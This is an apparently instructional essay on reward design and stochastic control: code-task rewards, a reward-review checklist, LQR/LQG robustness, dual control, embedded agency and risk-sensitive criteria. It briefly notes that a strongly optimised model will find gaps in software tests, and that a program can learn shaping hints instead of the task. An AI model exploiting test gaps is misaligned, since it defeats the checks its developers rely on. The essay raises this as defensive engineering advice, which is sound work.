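For some tasks, a program can check the result, and the developer can use the outcome as the reward. If a language model writes code, a compiler can check whether the code is valid and software tests can run it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on rewards for writing, repairing and testing software, and recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever possible. A test suite gives the same result each time, while a reward model's scores can change whenever its developers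 retrain it.

A pass-or-fail reward is sparse, however. Many current methods generate a group of answers to each problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is $0.95^8$, or 66%. When that happens, all the scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Developers respond by shaping the reward. Some systems in the survey give partial credit, for example to code that compiles but fails its tests, or code whose structure resembles a known solution. Other tasks produce little or no code that can be run. An autocompleted fragment may not work on its own, so its reward usually measures how closely it resembles what a programmer wrote. Rewards for summaries of code often count words shared with a reference summary, and Masud and colleagues point out that this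 measures similarity in wording better than correctness.

People also want software to be readable and secure, but adding these qualities to the reward brings back the problem of weights. Suppose a working program scores 1 for passing its tests and 0.1 for readability, while a broken one scores 0 for tests and 0.9 for readability. If readability has a weight of 2, the broken program gets the higher reward, 1.8 compared with 1.2. Posterior-GRPO, one of the systems in the survey, adds a similar score for the model's reasoning, but avoids this problem by awarding it only when the code works.

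Suppose a passing program earns 1 plus its readability and a failing one earns 0. Every passing program then scores higher than every failing one, but the average reward can still favour a model that fails more often. A model that always passes with a readability of 0.5 averages 1.5, while one that passes 90% of the time with a readability of 1 averages 1.8. Giving readability a weight of 0.1 reverses the order, with averages of 1.05 and 0.99. The designer still has to decide how many more failures to accept for better readability, and the break-even formula for crashes applies here too.

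Tests can also pass code that has errors nobody thought to test for, and a model under strong optimisation will tend to find these gaps (discussed in a later section).

### A checklist for reviewing a reward function

1. List the outcomes that matter, and find a per-step measure of each that adds up to its value for the whole run. Then say in one sentence what the total means. If that is difficult, the reward is probably mixing the goal with hints.

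2. Put any shaping in a separate function, preferably a potential that is zero wherever a run can end. During training, plot the total with and without it. If only the shaped total is rising, the program is learning the hints rather than the task.

3. Add up by hand the totals for a success, a failure, doing nothing and going in circles. Ask people who will have to live with the system to rank the same four runs.

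4. Calculate the failure rate at which acting and doing nothing score the same, and ask whether anyone would accept it.

5. Find out what the learning software does to the reward, including any clipping, rescaling or discounting.

6. Train again with a different algorithm, different settings and a different layout of the task. Judge the results by the true goal, not by the reward used in training.

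7. If the reward comes from human comparisons, test whether the odds multiply on new ones, and look for groups of people who disagree.

8. If the reward comes from automatic checks, read some of the outputs that passed, including the highest-scoring ones.

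## Checking what the model assumes about noise and knowledge

A well-written objective can still lead to bad decisions if the optimiser averages it over the wrong possibilities. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging noise that raises the cost without changing the best action. But in some systems, an error of just over 1% in one number makes the optimal controller unstable.

### The standard assumptions and their tests

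Most of the tests use prediction errors. The engineer subtracts the model's prediction from what actually happened at each step, then looks for patterns in the differences.

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The noise has the assumed distribution | Compare the errors with that distribution, especially the largest ones |
| The noise is independent over time | Correlate each error with the one before it |
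| The noise does not depend on the action | Compare the spread of errors after small and large actions |
| The model is correct | Predict data that played no part in fitting it, then vary each parameter in simulation until the controller fails |
| The sensors reveal the state | Check that no two states could produce the same readings indefinitely, and that older readings do not improve predictions |
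| The rules stay fixed | Compare recent errors with those from when the engineer fitted the model |
| The environment does not react to the policy | Compare the results of the same action under different policies |

With 1,000 independent errors, the correlation between successive errors falls between about −0.06 and 0.06 in 95% of cases. A correlation of 0.3 would suggest that the state leaves something out, such as the warm radiator from the first section. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a formal statistical test for such omissions. But if a sensor reports only how fast the temperature changes, no amount of data from it can show whether a steady room is at 18 or 20 degrees.

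Feedback can also hide a wrong model. Suppose a controller always requests a correction of 0.618 times the room's temperature error, and the logged error falls to about 0.382 of its previous value each hour. This would happen if the room held its temperature and the unit had the assumed strength. It would also happen if errors grew by 31% an hour on their own and the unit were 1.5 times as strong as assumed, because 1.31 − 1.5 × 0.618 is also about 0.38. To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to vary the input so that it isn't always the same multiple of the error.

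### Noise that leaves the best action unchanged

In the one-room problem with both cost weights equal to 1, the best gain is 0.618 and the cost-to-go is $Px^2$ with $P = 1.618$. Now suppose a random draught $w$ changes the temperature each hour, so $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$. The draughts have mean zero and variance $s^2$, and they are independent of each other and of the heating. Over a long run, the controller minimises the average cost per hour, $h$, and the Bellman equation becomes

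$$h + Px^2 = \min_u \left\{ x^2 + u^2 + P\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x+u+w)^2\big] \right\} = \min_u \left\{ x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 \right\} + Ps^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $u$, so the gain is still 0.618. The noise only adds $h = 1.618s^2$ to the average hourly cost. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* confirms this numerically for a similar system, where the gain stays constant and the cost grows as the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3.

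Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established this property, called *certainty equivalence*, in the 1950s. A planner can solve the problem as if the future were known, then replace the unknown quantities with their best forecasts. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and draughts are forecast to cool it by 1 degree in the next hour, with no further change expected. The best action is to add 0.618 degrees of heat, whether the forecast is certain or the draughts are equally likely to cool the room by 3 degrees or warm it by 1.

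Replacing each random quantity with its mean is ambiguous, because the result depends on how the engineer writes the model. If a quantity $a$ is equally likely to be 1 or 9, its mean is 5. But if the engineer writes the model in terms of $b = \sqrt{a}$, the mean of $b$ is 2, which gives $a = 4$. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, avoid this ambiguity by averaging actions instead. Their controller works out the best action for each way the uncertainty could turn out, then averages those actions using what it has observed so far.

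Certainty equivalence requires linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. If the pipes freeze below some temperature, the extra damage is not quadratic, and a wider spread of possible draughts justifies more heating. Limits on the input also matter. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that a certainty-equivalent controller with limited inputs is optimal when it plans one step ahead, but for longer plans the proof covers only part of the state space.

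Engineers also use "certainty equivalence" to mean treating a fitted model as if it were true. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that the extra cost grows with the square of the model error. In the one-room problem, underestimating the unit's strength by 10% raises the cost by about 0.15%, and underestimating it by 20% raises the cost by about 0.6%. The squared relationship holds only if the error is small enough for the controller to remain stable.

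### Noise that depends on the action

Now suppose that the heating unit is erratic, so that stronger heating also has a less predictable effect. If the noise variance is $u^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[(x+u+w)^2] = (x+u)^2 + u^2$, and the equation for $P$ is

$$Px^2 = \min_u \left\{ x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 + Pu^2 \right\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a gain of $K = P/(1+2P)$. Substituting it back gives $P^2 - 2P - 1 = 0$, so $P = 1 + \sqrt{2} = 2.414$ and $K = 0.414$. The controller now responds less strongly because every unit of heating also adds noise. If an engineer ignored this noise and kept the gain at 0.618, the cost would be about 21% higher.

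Control engineers call this *multiplicative noise*, because the random term multiplies the action or the state. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) warns that ignoring it can make a system unstable. In the room, with a gain of 0.618, the average squared error grows without limit when the noise variance exceeds about $2.24u^2$, although a smaller gain would still keep it bounded.

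Multiplicative noise can also call for stronger control. If the noise grows with the temperature error instead of the heating, with variance $0.25x^2$, the best gain rises from 0.618 to 0.69. A larger error now creates more noise, so it is worth removing faster.

*Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) points out that multiplicative noise can also represent doubt about the model. An engineer who does not know the unit's strength could treat it as varying at random, which would make the controller more cautious. But a fixed unknown strength is different from one that changes every hour, because the controller can learn the fixed one.

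### Estimating the state separately from controlling it

A real thermometer has errors, so the controller has to estimate the temperature. Linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG) adds Gaussian noise and imperfect measurements to the LQR problem. Its solution combines the LQR gain with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the state from the model and then corrects the prediction using the latest reading.

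Suppose the draughts and the thermometer's errors both have variance 1. The filter predicts the temperature from its last estimate and the heating since then, and moves that prediction 0.618 of the way towards the new reading. This number equals the control gain because both come from the same equation, which the filter uses with noise variances in place of the controller's cost weights. The controller then multiplies the new estimate by its usual gain, as if the estimate were exact.

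Under the *separation principle*, an engineer can design the filter from the noise variances and the controller from the cost weights, without either design affecting the other. This works because the filter subtracts the known effect of the heating, so no action changes the estimate's accuracy. If the noise depends on the action, actions can change that accuracy. *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2022) shows that the engineer must then compute the filter and controller gains together to get the best linear controller.

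### Doyle's counterexample

LQR controllers tolerate large errors in the model. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the standard result for systems that run in continuous time, have one input and measure every state. The system remains stable if the input is anywhere from half as strong as the model assumes to arbitrarily stronger. Alternatively, if the strength is right, the loop's response can lag by up to 60 degrees more than assumed, or a sixth of a cycle. (The room controller acts once an hour, so it has a narrower range. It becomes unstable if the unit is more than 3.2 times as strong as assumed.)

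The Kalman filter is robust in a similar way. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, recount that engineers long hoped LQG would be robust too, since it combines the two. In 1978, John Doyle showed with a two-state example that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all. In continuous time, with dots for rates of change, his system is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + mu + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

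The controller sees only $y$, which is $x_1$ plus measurement noise $v$ of intensity 1. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The true strength of the input is $m$, but the engineer designs the controller for $m = 1$. The optimal controller applies $u = -f(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2)$, where hats mark estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between $y$ and $\hat{x}_1$. Solving the two Riccati equations gives

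$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both gains are 10. Whether disturbances die out then depends on the roots of

$$s^4 + 16s^3 + 66s^2 + (200m - 184)s + (101 - 100m).$$

The system is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires all the coefficients to be positive. The last coefficient is positive only if $m$ is below 1.01. The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on such polynomials, gives a lower limit on $m$ of about 0.93. If the true strength is 1.02, which is 2% above the assumed value, a disturbance eventually doubles in size about every 16 units of time.

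The table compares this controller with two others for the same system.

| Controller | True input strengths for which it is stable |
|---|---|
| LQR, measuring both states | Above 0.2 |
| LQG, measuring $x_1$ only | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| The same, with a filter designed for heavy noise at the input | 0.27 to 3.1 |

A controller optimal for its model can therefore fail when the model is wrong by just over 1%. The filter has no direct measurement of $x_2$ and estimates it partly from the input the controller commanded. If the input is stronger than assumed, the estimate is wrong, and the controller acts on it.

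Choosing other weights does not solve the problem, because the upper limit on $m$ is $1 + 1/(fd)$ and both gains are always greater than 4, which keeps the limit below 1.0625. Giving the filter a false description of the noise does help. In the last row of the table, the engineer designs the filter as if a disturbance of intensity one million entered through the input alone. This technique, called *loop transfer recovery*, can restore most of the robustness of LQR, but if the original model was right, the average cost is higher than with the optimal filter.

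The problem in Doyle's constructed example also occurs in realistic designs. Bernhardsson and Åström examine a six-state model of an aircraft in gusty wind, taken from a well-known textbook. The textbook's second design adds penalties on two of the states to damp a vibration. The vibration shrinks, but a 5% change in the strength of the aircraft's response now makes the system unstable. This doesn't show up in the cost or the simulated flight, so engineers have to vary the model to find out where each design fails.

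They can also choose a controller for the worst model within some range (see the next section). Hansen and Sargent show in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that a form of certainty equivalence still holds in this case. A decision maker who distrusts the model can optimise as before and change only the forecasts.

### When information has value

In LQG, no action improves the estimate, so the controller never has a reason to act just to learn. In many other problems, it does. Suppose a robot's charger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a stairwell is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 and opening the wrong one loses 20. The robot can also look through a dirty window. Each look loses 1 and independently has an 80% chance of showing the correct door.

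| Rule | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Open a door at once | −5 |
| Look once, then open the door indicated | 3 |
| Look until one door is two looks ahead, then open it | 5.3 |

The third rule is the best possible. After two looks that agree, the robot has a $0.64/0.68 = 94\%$ chance of being right, and the benefit of another look is smaller than its cost. If the two looks disagree, the robot is back at 50% and should keep looking.

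This is a *partially observed* problem. The charger's position is part of the state, but the robot has only a *belief* about it, a probability for each possible position. The belief summarises everything the robot has seen, so a planner can treat it as the state and apply the Bellman equation as before. But there are many more possible beliefs than positions. Even with two doors, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1, and with many hidden quantities exact planning becomes infeasible.

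### Learning the model while using it

The hidden quantity can also be part of the model. Suppose the room's unit is a heat pump, and the installer may have connected it the wrong way round. A command to heat the room by 1 degree is then equally likely to heat it or cool it by 1 degree. The average effect is zero, so a certainty-equivalent controller never switches the unit on. If the room is 4 degrees off target, the cost is 16 an hour, or 160 over ten hours. In a room without noise, a tiny test command would show within an hour which way the unit is connected. The first hour would still cost about 16, but the optimal controller could then remove the error for a further cost of about 26.

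In 1960 and 1961, Alexander Feldbaum called this problem *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and reveals something about it. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain it using a system like the one-room problem. The controller has a belief about the unknown input strength, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With equal weights on the next error and the action, the best action for a single step is

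$$u = -\frac{\mu}{1 + \mu^2 + \sigma^2}\,x.$$

In one experiment, the estimate of the input strength has mean 1 and variance 10, and the true strength is 2. A controller that knew the true strength would use a gain of 0.4. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the variance and uses 0.5, while the cautious formula gives 0.083. Caution prevents large mistakes, but small actions reveal little about the input strength. If the variance is large enough, the cautious controller hardly acts and hardly learns, so it stays cautious. Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*.

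A controller can avoid this trap by treating the unknown strength as part of the hidden state and planning over its beliefs, as the robot does with the doors. It then takes into account that a larger action now will allow better actions later. This gives the ideal balance between learning and performing, given the initial belief. But Klenske and Hennig note that even their one-variable example has no closed-form solution when the controller plans two steps ahead, so they extend an approximation that control engineers developed in the 1970s.

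They compared it with three other controllers on four small simulated tasks. The first knew the true parameters. The second was certainty-equivalent and learned only from the data it happened to encounter. The third added an *exploration bonus*, a term in the objective that rewards the controller for reducing its uncertainty. The table gives average costs over 50 runs.

| Task | True parameters known | Certainty-equivalent | Exploration bonus | Approximate dual control |
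|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable system | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart with a period when errors are free | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart with one irrelevant unknown | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart whose model allows for drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

The second task shows the advantage of planning ahead. The cart has to stay still for the first few steps, then its position does not matter for a while, and then it has to follow a path precisely. The dual controller waits until the middle period to experiment. The controller with the bonus experiments from the start, when errors are heavily penalized, because the bonus does not take into account when experiments would do little harm. In the third task, the bonus controller also tries to learn an unknown that has almost no effect on the path.

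Dual control had the lowest average cost of the three controllers that had to learn, but its advantage over certainty equivalence is clear only in the second task. In the others, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The results for the bonus depend on how large the experimenters made it, so they are not strong evidence against bonuses in general.

Most learning programs use simpler methods of exploration. An *ε-greedy* program takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. *Thompson sampling* draws one model at random from the current belief and acts as if it were true. *Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Gaussian Systems* (2011) describes both as ad hoc because neither calculates the value of the information an action would provide. Both can work well when a program can restart the task many times, but a machine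 in a single continuous run may not be able to recover from a bad experiment.

*Simultaneous active parameter estimation and control using sampling-based Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that with an exploration bonus, the designer decides how much to explore instead of the algorithm calculating it. The bonus also rewards something the designer doesn't want for its own sake, so it needs the same treatment as shaping.

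### Environments that contain, copy or predict the agent

All the methods so far assume that the agent affects its environment only through its actions. This is never exactly true. For example, the computer that runs the heater program gives off a little heat, so the program's calculations warm the room. An engineer can ignore this heat, but other violations of the assumption matter more.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, so he is outside the world he is trying to control and can hold a complete model of it in his head. Emmy is part of her world. She is too small to model it in full, and it can change the parts she is made of. Their example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments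 it considers contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to turn the usual objections to AIXI into theorems, using a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

Even choosing the best action becomes difficult for an agent that can reason about itself. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a program can take $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof of a statement such as "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". If it finds a proof that 5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A program that searches for long enough takes the smaller amount, $5. If the statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic any claim about what follows from taking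 10 is automatically true if the program never takes 10. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable, so the program finds a proof.

Few real controllers search for proofs about their own code, so this is mainly a problem for the theory of ideal agents. A more ordinary counterpart arises in probability when an agent is certain it will not take an action. The agent cannot work out what to expect if it did, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Learning programs usually avoid this by exploring, which gives every action some chance of being taken.

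An environment can also run a copy of the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that does this to find out what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent earns 1 if its actual action is the same and loses 1 otherwise. It is therefore rewarded for ignoring its rewards, and the reward can't be predicted from a description of the environment that leaves out the agent's program.

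Prediction is the most practical case, because people learn how machines behave. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use the example of self-driving cars. Once drivers know that a type of car always gives way, they cut in front of it more often. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about someone whose choice has already been predicted. Bell and colleagues' numerical version of that problem can be read as a choice between holding a lane and yielding:

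| Policy | Average reward when holding | Average reward when yielding | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Hold half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always yield | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under every policy, yielding earns 5 more than holding, because the other drivers have already formed their expectations. But the more often the car yields, the worse other drivers treat it, so the best policy is to always hold. The usual Bellman equation fails here because the best policy never takes the action with the higher value.

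Q-learning and similar programs shift towards whichever action has the higher estimated value. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning it takes only actions that are best when other agents expect that policy. In this example, only "always yield" is ratifiable, so the program can settle only on the worst policy in the table.

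Some programs never settle on a policy. Suppose an agent must hide in one of two cities from a pursuer who knows its policy. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy program whose exploration decays to zero cannot settle on that policy, because it always gives most of the probability to one city.

A learner can avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, although Bell and colleagues leave open how practical that is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a program that keeps a set of possible models, without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. The program finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles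 only problems with a single state.

A company can easily miss the problem if it tests its cars by picking a driving style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, so they respond to what they know of its usual behaviour. The test therefore compares holding with yielding within one row of the table, and yielding wins by 5. To compare the policies themselves, the company would have to use one style in one city and the other in a similar city, for long enough that local drivers learn what to expect.

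## Deciding how to weigh rare bad outcomes

A designer who knows all the probabilities must still decide how much a small chance of a large loss should count. Suppose option A always costs 10, while option B costs nothing with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1. B's expected cost is 8, so an optimiser that minimises expected cost chooses B. It would also choose B if the possible loss were 8,000 with probability 0.001, because the expected cost would still be 8.

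### What an average already expresses

Minimising expected cost is risk-neutral in units of cost, but it can be risk-averse in other units. LQR squares the temperature error, so a certain error of 2 degrees has a cost of 4, while a coin toss between errors of 0 and 3 degrees has an expected cost of 4.5. The controller therefore avoids the coin toss, even though the coin toss has a mean error of only 1.5 degrees.

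A designer who is uneasy about B should first check whether 80 is the right cost for the bad outcome, using the same break-even reasoning as for crashes. If the designer would be indifferent between A and B at a 5% chance of the bad outcome, that outcome should cost 10/0.05 = 200, not 80. B's mean cost is then 20, compared with 10 for A, so the ordinary average already favours A.

It also matters whether the aversion applies to each step or to the total. Suppose a machine makes the choice 1,000 times, and the designer scores each option by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes. Scoring each step this way gives 80 for B and 10 for A, so the machine always chooses A, for a total cost of 10,000. If the losses from B are independent, B's total averages 8,000 over all runs and about 9,300 over the worst tenth, so applying the same criterion to the total favours B.

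Now suppose a single fault, present in a tenth of runs, makes every use of B in those runs cost 80. The worst tenth of runs then cost 80,000 each. A per-step criterion gives the same scores as before, because its scores don't depend on whether the bad steps occur in the same runs.

Per-step aversion keeps the objective a sum over time, so the Bellman equation still applies. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses this approach to plan when the state is uncertain. At each step, the planner averages the immediate cost over the worst of the possible states. In a simulated pushing task, this reduced collisions with obstacles by about 40%, but the planner reached its goal less often.

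### Scoring the total cost

Several criteria apply risk aversion to the total cost $C$. The designer can add a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance to the mean, or use the exponential criterion

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to large costs. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. A worst-case criterion uses only the largest possible cost.

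| Criterion | The designer chooses | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing more | 10 | 8 |
| Mean plus 0.005 times the variance | $\lambda$ | 10 | 10.9 |
| Exponential, $\theta = 0.005$ | $\theta$ | 10 | 9.6 |
| Exponential, $\theta = 0.01$ | $\theta$ | 10 | 11.6 |
| Average of the worst half | $\tau$ | 10 | 16 |
| Average of the worst tenth | $\tau$ | 10 | 80 |
| Worst case | Which outcomes count as possible | 10 | 80 |

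B's score is also the highest certain cost the designer would accept to avoid B. With $\theta = 0.01$, this is 11.6, which is 3.6 more than B's mean cost. With the worst-tenth criterion, it is 79, almost ten times the mean.

For small $\theta$, the exponential criterion is roughly the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. The choice switches from B to A at about $\theta = 0.0061$. This value depends on the units of cost, so a designer who switches from pounds to pence has to divide $\theta$ by 100. The fraction $\tau$ has no units and is easier to explain to someone outside engineering. But the average cost of B's worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes is $8/\tau$ when $\tau$ is at least 0.1, so A is better by this measure for every $\tau$ below 0.8.

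A variance penalty can lead to bad choices because it counts unusually low costs against an option. For example, a coin toss between costs of 0 and 10 can never cost more than A. But it has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with $\lambda = 0.3$ it scores 12.5, which is worse than A's score. The exponential criterion and CVaR never score an option worse than another that always costs at least as much.

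Sometimes the designer wants the agent to take risks. A program that searches for new algorithms can discard its failures, so only its best results matter. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, propose maximising the average of the best fraction of returns for such tasks.

### Exponential cost as a contest with an adversary

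The exponential criterion has a second interpretation, in which an imaginary adversary changes the probabilities to raise the expected cost. The adversary pays a charge for moving away from the true probabilities $p$:

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\theta C}\big] = \max_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[C] - \frac{1}{\theta}D(q\,\|\,p) \right\}.$$

Here $q$ is the adversary's choice of probabilities and $D$ is the relative entropy, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. For B with $\theta = 0.01$, the adversary raises the chance of losing 80 from 10% to 19.8%. This raises the mean cost to 15.9, and subtracting the penalty $D/\theta$ of 4.3 gives the 11.6 in the table. A larger $\theta$ lowers the penalty for a given $q$, so the adversary shifts more probability toward costly outcomes.

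CVaR has a similar interpretation, in which the adversary faces no penalty for changing the probabilities but can multiply each by at most $1/\tau$. For the worst half ($\tau = 1/2$), it can double B's chance of a loss to 20%, which gives the mean of 16. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to connect risk with uncertainty about the model.

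Jacobson (1973) applied the exponential criterion to linear systems with quadratic costs in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, and control engineers have used it since. The best controller still multiplies the state by a gain, but the gain depends on the noise variance, so certainty equivalence fails. Jacobson also showed that these controllers solve certain two-player games.

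The one-room problem shows what this does to the gain. Both cost weights are 1, and random draughts of variance 1 disturb the room. In the Bellman equation, the next hour's cost-to-go has the weight $P/(1-2\theta P)$ instead of $P$, a change equivalent to the formula in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021). For a heater that runs indefinitely, the best gain then satisfies

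$$K^2 + K = \frac{1}{1-2\theta}.$$

The table compares the resulting controllers under random draughts and under a steady draught that warms the room by 1 degree an hour.

| $\theta$ | Gain $K$ | Average hourly cost, random draughts | Hourly cost, steady draught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary LQR) | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| Approaching 0.25 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

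A moderate $\theta$ of 0.1 raises the average cost under random draughts by only 2% and lowers the cost of a steady draught by 20%.

In this setting, the adversary chooses the draughts and incurs a penalty of $1/(2\theta)$ for each squared degree. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) works out this form of the problem and the condition under which it breaks down. The penalty is 5 per squared degree when $\theta$ is 0.1, and 2 when $\theta$ is 0.25. Even the best controller cannot keep the worst-case damage below 2 per squared degree, so if the penalty falls any further, the adversary can gain without limit. The exponential score is infinite for every controller once $\theta$ reaches 0.25, so it can no longer be used to rank them. Peter Whittle, who developed much of the theory of risk-sensitive control from the 1980s, called this "neurotic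 breakdown".

The last row of the table is also the *H-infinity* controller, which minimises the largest possible ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance. A steady draught is the worst pattern for this room, but with a gain of 1 the controller removes the whole error every hour, so the total cost is twice the sum of the squared draughts, whatever their pattern. The designer doesn't need probabilities, but has to specify what counts as a disturbance and how to scale disturbances of different kinds. Protecting against the worst case raises the average cost under random draughts by 24%.

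*Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) explains that any positive $\theta$ for which the problem has a solution gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind. The ratio must stay below the adversary's penalty. With $\theta = 0.2$, the penalty is 2.5 and the actual worst ratio is 2.28. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1995) extends the connection beyond linear systems, linking the two kinds of control for systems with finitely many states in the limit of small noise.

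### When the best action depends on past rewards

A controller using the exponential criterion does not need to remember past costs. Since $e^{\theta(\text{past}+\text{future})}$ equals $e^{\theta\,\text{past}}$ times $e^{\theta\,\text{future}}$, the past multiplies the score of every possible future by the same positive number, so it does not change their ranking. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, the mean and the exponential criterion are the only criteria that dynamic programming can optimise exactly without added memory.

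The example with 1,000 independent choices shows a drawback of this convenience. The exponential criterion with $\theta = 0.01$ gives B a total of about 11,600, so the machine chooses A every time, even though B's actual total would exceed A's in fewer than one run in 100.

An agent that penalises variance does need memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Suppose it maximises the mean return minus 3 times the variance. Always choosing the action worth 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the action worth 1 after a reward of 0, and the action worth 0 after a reward of 1, always gives a return of 1, for a score of 1. No policy that ignores the first reward scores as high.

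The state can include the return so far, which Ávila Pires and colleagues call the *stock*, but this alone does not fix the problem for a variance penalty. Once the agent knows its first reward, neither action involves any further chance. A planner that reapplied the penalty at this point would find no variance and choose the reward of 1, so the return would again be 1 or 2.

The planner therefore needs a fixed target as well. Suppose it scores each run by $G - 3(G-c)^2$, where $G$ is the return and $c$ is the target. If $c = 1$, a return of 1 scores 1 and a return of 2 scores −1, so an agent that has already received 1 now chooses a further reward of 0. The mean squared distance from a fixed target is smallest when the target is the mean return, and it then equals the variance. Trying different targets and keeping the one with the highest average score therefore gives the best policy under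 the original penalty.

CVaR can be handled in the same way, using the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(C) = \min_v \left\{ v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-v,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

The designer fixes a threshold $v$, finds the policy with the smallest average excess over it, and then searches over thresholds. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this use of the stock in 2011. Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise it. They prove that when the state includes the stock, their form of dynamic programming can maximise the mean of any function of the return in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. Discounted tasks require further conditions on the function. They also trained a single agent that could aim for different final scores in the video game Pong, depending on its starting stock.

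Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend defining the reward and the utility separately, with the utility as a function of the total reward. They point out that applying the function before averaging gives a different objective from applying it afterwards. If the designer squares each run's cost and then averages, A scores 100 and B scores 640, so A wins with the lower score. If the designer averages the costs and then squares the means, A still scores 100 but B scores 64, so B wins. Squaring first suits someone who cares about each run, while averaging first suits someone who cares only about the average over many runs.

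A curved utility can also break the guarantee that potential-based shaping, which adds the same constant to every return, leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding 150 to every total cost in the example changes the mean squares to 25,600 for A and 25,540 for B, so B is now preferred. Vamplew and colleagues suggest keeping the shaping reward separate so that the program can still calculate the true utility.

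They also argue that the user should choose the level of risk after seeing its consequences. One program can learn policies for several values of $\tau$ at once, and the user can compare how those policies behave. Most people would find it easier to choose between two routes for a robot than between $\tau = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$.

### Learning the whole distribution

To use any of these criteria, a learning program needs to estimate more than the mean return. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state. Estimating the distribution does not by itself make a program cautious, because the designer still has to choose how to rank the distributions, and many such programs rank them by their means.

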